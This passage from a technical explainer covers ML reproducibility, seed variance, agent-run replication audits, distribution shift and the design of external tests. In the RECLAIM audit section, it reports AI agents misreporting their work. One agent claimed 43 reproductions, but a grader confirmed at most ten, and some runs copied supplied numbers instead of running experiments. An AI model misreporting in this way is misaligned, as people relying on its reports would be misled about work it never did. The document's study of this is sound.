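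- by how well the model ranked people by risk,
- by the accuracy of its predicted probabilities,
- by the error in its predicted times.

Choosing models by the accuracy of their probabilities instead of their ranking made the probabilities of neural and tree-based methods considerably more accurate and barely worsened their ranking. Models chosen by the error in their predicted times beat a baseline that makes the same prediction for everyone 72% of the time, compared with about half the time for models chosen by either of the other two measures. A team that copies every layer correctly but chooses its model by a different measure could therefore match the original on one score and miss it on another.

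### How much two runs of the same code differ

Even a perfectly rebuilt model will not score exactly the same as the original. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained many networks 100 times each, varying the random seed while keeping the data, settings, software and type of hardware fixed. The table shows how much accuracy varied on held-out images from the same collection as the training images. ViT-B is a different type of network and, in this case, had already learned from a larger collection of images.

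| Network | Dataset | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 0.61 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 67.9% | 1.41 | 6.6 |
| ResNet-101 | Oxford Flowers | 81.0% | 1.78 | 9.0 |
| ViT-B, pretrained | Oxford Flowers | 99.6% | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last column compares the best of 100 runs with the worst, so two ordinary runs differ by much less. But published scores don't always come from ordinary runs. Suppose a team trains ResNet-101 on the flowers ten times and publishes the best result. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.7 points here. A faithful copy trained once would then fall 2.7 points short on average, even with no errors in it. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10,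 the same practice adds less than 0.3 points.

How much scores vary between copies of the same model also depends on how long they are trained. After 10 epochs, 100 copies of a small network called ResNet-20 averaged 75.9% on CIFAR-10, and the best and worst were 11 points apart. After 200 epochs, they averaged 91.2% and were only 1.2 points apart. Anyone who rebuilds a model but stops training early should expect a lower and less predictable score.

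In practice, rebuilding a model usually changes the software and hardware as well. Coakley and Gundersen cite an experiment by Pham and colleagues in which such factors alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%. These effects do not simply add to those of the random seed, so a team cannot calculate the combined effect by measuring each one separately.

Variation between training runs can reverse a comparison. Reimers and Gurevych re-trained two systems for finding names in text, with published F1 scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. Across many random seeds, the system with the lower published score tended to do better.

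### Audits of many papers

Individual cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. Edward Raff, who later led the review of reproducibility research described in the first section, tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without using the original code. By 2019 he had succeeded with 162, or 64%.

AI agents have since made larger audits affordable. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. For each paper, they chose the cheapest experiment that supports the main claim and fixed in advance how close a new result had to be to the published one. Four AI agents then each tried the experiment once. A separate language model graded the attempts from the logs and output files, because agents' own reports are unreliable. One agent reported 43 successes, but the grader confirmed at most ten of them.

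| What the authors had released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The percentages are uncertain because each group has so few papers. The Wilson interval is 26% to 58% for the first group and 7% to 31% for the last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent that did best in the first group, reproduced only 12% of the papers without code, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its result for papers without weights is not clearly different from either of these results.

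Missing code may not have caused the whole difference, because authors decide what to release, and papers without code may also describe methods that are harder to build. A better test would use only papers that have code and give the same agent each paper with and without it.

People helped by AI agents did much better in the *ReproBridge* study. Five people, working separately from the released code, tried to reproduce 1,463 numbers in the main tables of the 36 papers. Wang and colleagues counted a published number as reproduced if it lay within about three standard deviations of the average of the five new results, or within 1% of that average, whichever range was wider. For example, if the new results were 90%, 91%, 92%, 93% and 94%, any published figure from 87.2% to 96.8% would pass.

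By this standard, 70.3% of the published numbers matched the new ones, 12.5% did not, and the rest could not be checked because of missing files, faulty code or a lack of computing power. Among the experiments that people managed to run, 85% of the published numbers matched. The test is fairly generous, because in about a third of the successes the new results differed from one another by more than a tenth of the published value. The papers were also a favourable selection, because all had code and the conference had picked them as among its best.

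The largest effort was a public event that the AI company Hugging Face ran with the website alphaXiv. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to use their AI agents to try to reproduce papers from that conference between 15 July and 2 August. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266, or 12%. In 23%, at least one claim was contradicted or disputed.

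These figures are weaker evidence about the papers than their size suggests, because a confirmed claim may be minor and many attempts used smaller experiments than the original. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each for computing, which does not pay for training a large network. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so in each case at least one team was wrong or had run a different experiment.

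Studies that use a commercial language model face a further obstacle, because the company may change or withdraw the model. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) looked at 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The team reproduced two in part and none in full.

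### Whether the rebuilder is at fault

When a result fails to reproduce, its author can reply that the other team made a mistake, and the failures in *RECLAIM* suggest that this is often true. A language model assigned each run a main outcome based on its record.

| Main outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment, but the score was too far off | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking any part against the paper | 63 |
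| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Tested the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment, or copied a number supplied with the code | 22 |
| Unclassified | 28 |

About three quarters of the classified failures came from agent errors or obstacles such as incompatible software, so they are not evidence against the papers. Agents also tended to stop early, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of the available computing time. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money, so the four agents did not include the strongest models of the time. The 41% in the first group is therefore a poor estimate of how many papers are sound.

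The authors were sometimes at fault, though. For seven papers, the model's released description or configuration gave a setting that differed from the one in the paper, so an agent that relied on the wrong file would test something the authors had not described.

The 76 runs that carried out the right experiment but got the wrong score are the hardest to interpret. The cause could be an unlucky random seed, different hardware, an undetected mistake by the agent or an error in the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell these apart, because no person repeated the experiments on the same computers.

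In *ReproBridge*, five people confirmed 1,029 of the published numbers, and four AI models then tried to reproduce the same numbers from the same code. The weakest model reproduced 67.6% of them and the strongest 89.2%. Since people had already reproduced these numbers, nearly all the failures must be due to the AI models, the time limit or chance.

Better instructions removed most of these failures. Wang and colleagues first had an agent work through each paper, repair the code and write down every decision the paper had left open. With this material, success rates rose to between 90.8% and 94.7%. In one round of tests, 813 failures became successes and 136 successes became failures. In 348 of the 813 cases, the first attempt had run to the end but produced a wrong number, which would have looked like evidence against the paper without the later success.

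A failed rebuild can reveal a weakness in a paper even if the result is correct. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* argues that if nobody can obtain a result without the original code, the paper may not have identified what makes the method work. Rerunning the code cannot show whether it has, because the code may contain a bug that improves the score. A rebuild from the description alone would be unlikely to repeat that bug.

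It is most informative to run the original code and also rebuild the model from the paper. If the original code reproduces the score and the rebuild does not, as with DIIN, the published score is probably accurate for that code, and some difference between the two programs explains the gap. Comparing the number of weights, or the output of each component on the same input, narrows the search for that difference. If neither program reproduces the score, the published score is in doubt.

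### How a faulty rebuild can look like distribution shift

Suppose a paper reports 95% accuracy, and a second team rebuilds the model and gets 89% on the original test set and 84% on its own patients. The rebuilt model was already six points below the published figure on the original data, so the drop on new data is five points. Without the test on the original data, the team might attribute all 11 points to the new hospital.

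The error from rebuilding a published model can be as large as the typical drop in accuracy on new data. Recht and colleagues rebuilt a Fisher-vector model that fell 17 points short of its published accuracy, which is more than any drop they measured on new ImageNet photographs, although the shortfall was in top-5 accuracy and the drops were in top-1 accuracy.

Comparing the rebuilt model's own scores on old and new data avoids mistaking a poor rebuild's lower accuracy for an effect of the new data. A smaller error may remain if weaker models lose more accuracy on new data. According to the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10, a model that scores 95% on the old test set loses 7.1 points on the new one, while a poor copy that scores 92% loses 9.2 points.

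| Comparison | Apparent effect of new images |
|---|---|
| Original model on old and new images | 7.1 points |
| Rebuilt model on old and new images | 9.2 points |
| Published score against rebuilt model on new images | 12.2 points |

The second row correctly describes the copy but overstates what the original model would have lost. How much this matters depends on the dataset. After the correction by Engstrom and colleagues, weak and strong models lost about the same number of points on ImageNet.

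Rebuilding a model with better training can also hide part of the drop in accuracy on new data. A ResNet-50 trained with the 2021 settings scores 80.4% on the old ImageNet photographs and, by the line relating old to new accuracy, about 69% on the new ones. Against a published score of 76%, that looks like a drop of 7 points, whereas a model trained the old way would have lost almost 12.

Using the original weights avoids most of these problems, as long as the team also prepares the inputs in the original way. If a network trained on pixel values between 0 and 1 receives values between 0 and 255, it may fail on X-rays from any hospital. The team can catch this kind of mistake by running the same program on the original test images. That test will not catch faults that affect only the new data, such as reading the new hospital's labels in the wrong order, so the team also has to check a sample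 of the new images and labels by eye.

Hospitals often cannot share the original test images. In that case, a second team can send its rebuilt model to the original authors for testing, or compare the two models on a public dataset. If neither is possible, the team can measure only the combined effect of the new model and the new data, so it should not attribute the whole difference in accuracy to distribution shift.

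A flawed rebuild matters less when the drop is very large. Gong and Serra tested their smaller onset detector on unaccompanied singing from Beijing opera, and it scored 34.3%, down from 86.5% on the original recordings of mostly instrumental music. Even if the network should have reached the published 90.3% on the original recordings, that shortfall of about four points is small compared with the 52-point drop.

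## Predicting and explaining a drop

When researchers test many models on the same old and new data, the drops often follow a pattern across models. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a model's accuracy on the original test closely predicted its accuracy on the rebuilt one. Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this can happen, though they stress that it may not be the true explanation.

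### Why old and new accuracy fall on a line

Suppose every image has a difficulty $\tau$ and every model has a skill $s$. The model classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. In each test set, the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The accuracy follows in three steps:

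1. Being right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the same as being right whenever $\tau + z < s$, where $z$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution.
2. The sum $\tau + z$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$.
3. The model's accuracy on the whole test set is therefore $\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$.

Now convert each accuracy to the probit scale by applying the inverse of $\Phi$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale the accuracy is $a = (s-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}$. Writing this for both test sets and eliminating $s$ gives a straight line:

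$$a_{\text{new}} = u\,a_{\text{old}} + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}.$$

If the new images are harder on average, $v$ is negative. If their difficulty varies as much as before, $u$ is 1, and every model's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. The published CIFAR-10 results come close to this pattern.

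| CIFAR-10 model | Drop in percentage points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-110 | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| Random features | 12.5 | 0.45 |

A drop of 3 points and one of 12.5 points can thus reflect the same increase in difficulty. The slope of 1.69 on the percentage scale is steep because a model near 100% has fewer points to lose, so it doesn't mean that newer models cope better with harder images. The slope is still evidence against test-set overfitting, since newer models would have fallen further on the probit scale if more of their score had come from tuning to the test set. On ImageNet the probit drop does grow slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for the best network. A small amount of overfitting could cause this, but so could other differences between the original and new photographs.

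The weak point of this account is that nobody observes difficulty directly. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each image by how strongly trained networks associate it with other classes. New test sets contained more high-scoring images, and this accounted for much of the drop. But a score computed from networks partly restates that the images are hard for networks. The ratings that Engstrom and colleagues collected from people are better evidence because they don't depend on any network.

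### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether such lines appear outside rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted old against new accuracy on the probit scale. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in new accuracy that a straight line explains.

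| Training data | New test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

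On CIFAR-10, changing the training settings, the length of training or the number of training images moved a model along the line relating old accuracy to new accuracy, but not off it. The Ben-David bound cannot explain this. It limits how far the new error can exceed the old one, so it can predict the new accuracy precisely only when the two errors are almost equal. In these experiments, the old accuracy predicted the new accuracy even though the two were far apart.

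Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple case with two classes, each a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. The shift moves the clouds in a random direction. When the data have many features, this movement has almost no effect on any particular linear classifier. The remaining effect comes from a change in the size and spacing of the clouds, which affects all classifiers alike. The proof requires that the direction of the shift be independent of the models. Pretraining on other data can break this condition, because those data may contain examples of the shift.

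They also used pretraining to separate two causes of the CIFAR-10 drop. Networks trained only on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10 images, but they cannot have fitted CIFAR-10's peculiarities. If such fitting caused the whole drop, these networks should do equally well on the old and rebuilt tests. Their accuracy still fell, though by less than that of other models with the same accuracy. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting the original collection, and part from new images that are harder for current methods.

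### Where the line breaks down

The most serious exception that Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer in images of tissue from several hospitals. Models that scored 95% on tissue from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and heavily altering the training images only reduced it.

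Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern, to an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts.

The relation between internal accuracy and accuracy on new data can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several datasets on which models with higher internal accuracy did worse on new data. On such datasets, a team that chooses its model by internal accuracy would discard the models that generalise best. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) links another breakdown of this relation to noisy data.

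A line can also lead to the wrong conclusion about what makes a model robust. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger models lost less accuracy on altered images because they were more accurate to begin with. After the researchers allowed for internal accuracy, size had a correlation of −0.36 with accuracy on the altered images in one family of networks.

To use a line for prediction, a team needs labelled new data and several models to fit the line to. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns that even a good fit can be spurious. Its warning concerns models trained on tabular data that had been converted into text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text).

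### A line does not rule out shortcuts

A model that gains internal accuracy from a shortcut should lose accuracy elsewhere. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks show accuracy on the line because their new data leave the shortcuts largely intact. If so, the line is not good evidence that shortcuts are rarely a problem.

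In the earlier example, the hospital marker agrees with the label 95% of the time in training. Three classifiers use the same core feature but give the marker different weights.

| Weight on the marker | Internal accuracy | New data, marker right 90% of the time | New data, marker right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Moderate | 92% | 91% | 81% |
| Best for the training data | 96% | 93% | 66% |

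At the first new hospital, models with higher internal accuracy also have higher external accuracy, even though they rely more on the marker. At the second, models with higher internal accuracy have lower external accuracy. Researchers cannot tell from a benchmark like the first hospital whether a method has removed the shortcut, and a method that had removed it would score lower.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a test exposes shortcuts, and show that the line relating models' accuracy on the original and new data disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still had such a line. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change a shortcut. An earlier paper, *Spawrious* (2023), makes a similar point about the new satellite images, which were taken several years after the training images but don't reverse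 the associations in the training data.

This argument concerns what a benchmark can measure and does not show that the high scores are wrong. If shortcuts usually also work in real use, an ordinary benchmark predicts accuracy there reasonably well.

A single line relating internal to external accuracy may also combine groups of examples that behave differently. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched common test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher internal accuracy tended to have lower external accuracy. Some groups contained more than half of the test set. Such a search can find reversed patterns by chance, so a group is more convincing when its images share a recognisable property, as the researchers report theirs do.

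### Training methods meant to generalise

If ordinary training puts models on a line, a better method should lift them above it. Researchers test such methods mainly on two collections of datasets. DomainBed, by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, contains seven image datasets, each with several sources. PACS, for example, shows the same seven classes in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three of these sources and test it on the fourth, using each source in turn as the test. WILDS contains ten datasets from practical uses, including the satellite, wildlife and tissue images described above.

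DomainBed compared 14 methods under the same conditions. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most earlier gains had come from inconsistent evaluation rather than better methods. WILDS showed that even methods that did well on artificial tasks still had large drops on real data.

On PACS, the accuracy of special methods differs little from that of ordinary training. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 85.5% for ordinary training and 82.6% to 86.3% for ten special methods. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training scores 83.8% and the best method 87.3%, but that method also uses a different network design. The two figures for ordinary training differ by 1.7 points,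 which is more than many of the claimed gains.

Rerunning methods can reverse their ranking. On wildlife photographs from camera locations left out of training, the published accuracy was 46.1% for ordinary training and 47.6% for CORAL, a method that makes the features from different sources statistically alike. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both, ordinary training reached 49.0% and CORAL 41.6%.

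*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) removes one source of such variation by keeping most of the network fixed and changing only the training objective. Ordinary training and IRM, a well-known method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every data source, both scored 62.2% on PACS. The paper's method scored 2.1 to 4.2 points higher on three datasets, though nobody has yet repeated this result.

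Special training methods may help more when a shortcut reverses. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) created artificial shortcuts in medical data. Some methods beat ordinary training, but the gain was clear only when the shortcut was so strong that ordinary training did worse than chance on the new data. Even then, they scored far below a model trained on data without the shortcut. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *ODP-Bench* that no method has improved substantially on ordinary training.

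Large pretrained models create a further difficulty for these benchmarks. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that data gathered from across the internet may already contain the styles that a test treats as new. Sketches, for example, may be an external test for a network trained on photographs, but not for CLIP. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the sources within standard benchmarks are not well separated and suggests that CLIP's high scores on them may partly reflect exposure to similar data during training.

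### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital often has thousands of new X-rays but no verified diagnoses for them. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on such images from its outputs alone.

**Confidence thresholds** estimate accuracy on new data from the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Suppose the model is 90% accurate on labelled data from the old source. The team finds the confidence that 90% of the old cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 78% of the new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 78%. A simpler method assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence. Both methods fail when the model is confidently wrong, as it may be when it follows a shortcut.

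**Agreement between models** can be used to predict a drop without labeling the new data. Christina Baek and colleagues found that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer tends to follow the same line. If agreement falls by 0.4 on the probit scale for every pair, a model with 95% accuracy on the old data should score about 89% on the new. The method needs several models, and it can't be used where accuracy doesn't follow a line, as with Camelyon17.

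**Disagreement bounds** aim to give a cautious upper limit on a model's error on new data instead of a best guess. Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg proposed training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on old data and disagree as often as possible on new data. Suppose the model's old error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old cases and 17% of new ones. The estimated limit on the new error is then $5 + (17-2) = 20\%$, plus a margin for sampling. The argument resembles the Ben-David bound, but considers only disagreements with the model in use instead of those between the worst pair of classifiers. It assumes that the model's error rises no more from old to new data than its disagreement with the critic does.

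Mishra and Liu (2025) noticed in *ODD* that old and new cases often overlap. When a new case looks like an old one, the critic has to both agree and disagree with the model, which tends to make the limit too pessimistic. They therefore train another classifier to tell old cases from new, and give less weight to disagreement on new cases that look old. The table shows their results on image datasets and one text dataset, for models trained without forcing the features of both sources to look alike.

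| Method | Average error of the estimate | Estimates no higher than the true accuracy | Average excess when too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in average confidence | 10.5 points | 16% | 12.3 points |
| Confidence threshold | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.2 points |
| Original disagreement bound | 15.3 points | 99% | 1.7 points |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% | 2.9 points |

The threshold gives the closest estimate but overstates accuracy about 71% of the time. ODD is further off on average, mostly because it underestimates accuracy, which is the safer error for a hospital deciding whether to use a model. But for models trained to make the sources look alike, only 73% of ODD's estimates stayed at or below the true accuracy. Such training can hide the differences that ODD has to detect.

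Yu and colleagues compared ten estimation methods, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most of the methods worked well on artificial changes such as blur, which earlier studies had mainly used, but they generally failed on natural shifts. Newer results haven't yet settled whether such methods can work on natural shifts. *ALSA* (2025) gives accurate estimates even when accuracy falls by more than 30%, but those cases are also artificial corruptions. A team can use these estimates to decide which data to label first, but not to replace the labels.

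### Detecting a shift is not the same as predicting harm

Hospitals and companies often monitor whether new inputs differ from old ones and treat a detected difference as a sign of lower accuracy. This monitoring can raise false alarms and can also miss real drops in accuracy.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, tested five models that classify, search, repair and translate computer code. A change in the programs' syntax lowered classification accuracy by 12.6% to 15.7%. Yet every detector they tried was little better than chance at distinguishing the changed programs from the original kind, with an AUC below 0.59. Similarly, networks could barely distinguish the images in the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test from the old ones. The code models were older ones such as CodeBERT, so the drop may be different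 in size for current systems.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) reports the opposite mistake. Guan and Zhou tested a pretrained tissue model on Camelyon17, using data from three hospitals as the reference and data from two others, which had different scanners, as the new data.

| New hospital | Distance from the reference, as a multiple of ordinary variation | Change in AUC |
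|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | about 130 | −0.25 |
| Hospital 5 | about 270 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The hospital with the larger shift by this measure had no loss of accuracy. A distance adds up every change in the images, including changes that don't affect the model's answers or that make the task easier. The model's confidence was more informative. Its predicted probabilities clustered near 50% at Hospital 4, while at Hospital 5 they separated healthy tissue from cancer. But this evidence comes from only two new hospitals, and a model can also be confident when it is wrong.

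### Splitting a drop into inputs and labels

Once a team has labels from both sources, it can estimate how much of a drop comes from different inputs and how much from a different relation between inputs and labels. It first uses importance weighting to give the old test cases the same mix of inputs as the new ones. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$\text{old} - \text{new} = \underbrace{(\text{old} - \text{weighted old})}_{\text{changed inputs}} + \underbrace{(\text{weighted old} - \text{new})}_{\text{changed relation}}.$$

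The model that was 97% accurate on adults and 77% on children had an overall accuracy of 95% on the old test set, where a tenth of the patients were children. At the new clinic, half are children. If the clinic also diagnoses pneumonia in children by different criteria, and this lowers the model's accuracy on them to 63%, its overall accuracy falls to 80%. Weighting the old accuracies by the new clinic's mix of patients gives 87%, so 8 points of the drop come from the larger share of children and 7 from the different criteria.

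The answer depends on the order of the steps. If the team instead gives the new cases the old mix of ages, the accuracy is 93.6%. The new criteria then account for 1.4 points and the larger share of children for 13.6. Both splits are correct. They differ because the new criteria lower accuracy only slightly when children are rare and much more when they are common. Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley values, which are 10.8 points for the age mix and 4.2 for the criteria. A team that reports only one split should state the order it used.

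Weighting can't cover new cases unlike anything in the old data, so the team should report accuracy on those cases separately. If the weights leave out a relevant feature, such as disease severity, its effect will look like a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

A fault in recording the data can also look like a change in the population. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model built from decision trees that predicts which customers will leave a music service. Recorded activity may fall because customers listen less or because a database fault records their activity as zero, but only real inactivity makes a customer more likely to leave. They tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the customers changed. Optimal transport matches each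 new record to a similar old one and borrows its label, which assumes that only the recording changed.

| What really changed | Error if the team assumes no change in F1 | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was true. When both causes were present, assuming no change gave more accurate estimates than either method. No one could tell from the new data alone which method to trust, so someone had to inspect the database. A hospital likewise has to check its scanners and image files before it attributes a drop in accuracy to a change in its patients.

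### A crossed test

The split above assumes a single model. If the model has changed as well, a team can separate the two effects by varying one thing at a time. When Anjidani and colleagues compare a model with its replacement, they also test the old model on the new data, so that each comparison changes only the data or only the model.

Suppose a published model scores 95% on dataset A. A second team rebuilds it and trains it on A. This version scores 88% on A's test set and 70% on dataset B. The team then uses the same code to train a model on part of B, and that model scores 86% on the rest.

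| Comparison | Difference | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Published and rebuilt model, both tested on A | 7 points | The model |
| Rebuilt model tested on A and on B | 18 points | The test data |
| Code trained on B and code trained on A, both tested on B | 16 points | The training data |
| Code trained and tested on A, and on B | 2 points | Both datasets |

The 7 points are the implementation gap, so distribution shift can't have caused them. The gap doesn't show which model is at fault. The team could investigate that by running the original weights or code on A.

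The 18-point drop was measured with a single set of weights, so the rebuild can't explain it. With 1,000 independent cases in each test, the 95% interval for the drop is about 14.5 to 21.5 points, so chance can't explain it either. The drop may still include more than distribution shift, because any leakage in A would have raised the 88% too.

The 16-point gain from training on B shows that the code can learn to classify B. If B's images were too blurred or its labels too unreliable to classify well, training on B would not have raised the score to 86%. Most of the 18-point drop therefore seems to come from a mismatch between A and B, such as a different scanner, a different definition of disease or a shortcut that works only in A. But the 86% comes from an internal test, so leakage or a shortcut within B may have raised it. B may also have more training cases than A. The team should repeat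 the comparison with equal numbers of training cases and with each patient on only one side of the split.

The 2-point difference is weak evidence that A and B are about equally hard. With 1,000 cases in each test, it could easily be due to chance. Harder cases in B could also have cancelled out the benefit of better training data.

Two more tests would narrow down the cause. The team could use A's test set to evaluate the model trained on B. If it scored about 70% there, each model would be fitted to its own source. If it scored 87%, B's training data would be better preparation for both test sets, perhaps because they are more varied. The team could also relabel a random sample of B by A's rules. If the rebuilt model's accuracy on that sample rose from 70% to 80%, the difference in labeling rules would account for about 10 of the 18 points.

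The original model might lose much less on B than the 25 points between 95% and 70%. If both models fall by the same amount on the probit scale, as models did on CIFAR-10, and the 95% is reliable, the original would score about 84% on B, a drop of 11 points. Only a test of the original weights on B can confirm this.

### What a convincing external test needs

A team should write down its plan before it sees any results. The plan should name the exact version of the model, the main measure, the cut-off for a positive result, the subgroups and the lowest acceptable performance. Otherwise the team can choose the measure or group of patients that gives the answer it prefers. Before testing the model on new data, the team should also run its software on the original test data and check the original evaluation for leakage.

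The number of cases depends on the precision the team needs. Measuring an accuracy of about 85% to within 3 percentage points takes about 540 independent cases. Measuring a sensitivity of 85% as precisely takes about 540 sick patients, which means testing about 54,000 people if the prevalence is 1%. The team can instead test a group with a higher share of sick patients, but then it has to recalculate the accuracy and the share of correct alarms for the real prevalence.

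The labels should mean the same thing in both datasets. In the British and Spanish COVID-19 data, even the time allowed between an X-ray and a laboratory test differed. If the definitions can't be matched, the team can have the same experts label a sample from each source to find out how much the definitions matter.

Whole hospitals or time periods should be kept out of training and tuning, because holding out a random tenth of every hospital's patients gives only an internal test, however many hospitals take part. Adding patients from one new hospital makes the estimate for that hospital more precise, but it doesn't show how much results vary between hospitals. The two new hospitals in Guan and Zhou's study gave opposite results, so testing at only one would have been misleading. Studies should therefore report each hospital's result as well as the average.

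Researchers with many models can check whether success on one external test predicts success on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does this for language models. Because better models tend to do better everywhere, it removes the part of each result that internal accuracy explains, then correlates what remains across pairs of external tests. If the correlation is small, a model's success on one external test adds little to what its internal accuracy already predicts about another.

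A team testing whether a method generalises should report the range of external scores over several random seeds, because a single run on Camelyon17 could lead to almost any conclusion. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular model is safe to use should test that model's exact weights.

Several checklists cover these points. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for medical prediction models, STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and the 2024 update of CLAIM is for medical imaging. REFORMS (2024), by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, covers machine learning across the sciences and includes questions about leakage. A checklist improves the description of a study, but a fully described test may still be badly designed. Publishing the weights, together with the model's answer and the correct label for every test case where privacy allows, is more useful because other researchers can then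 run comparisons the first team left out.
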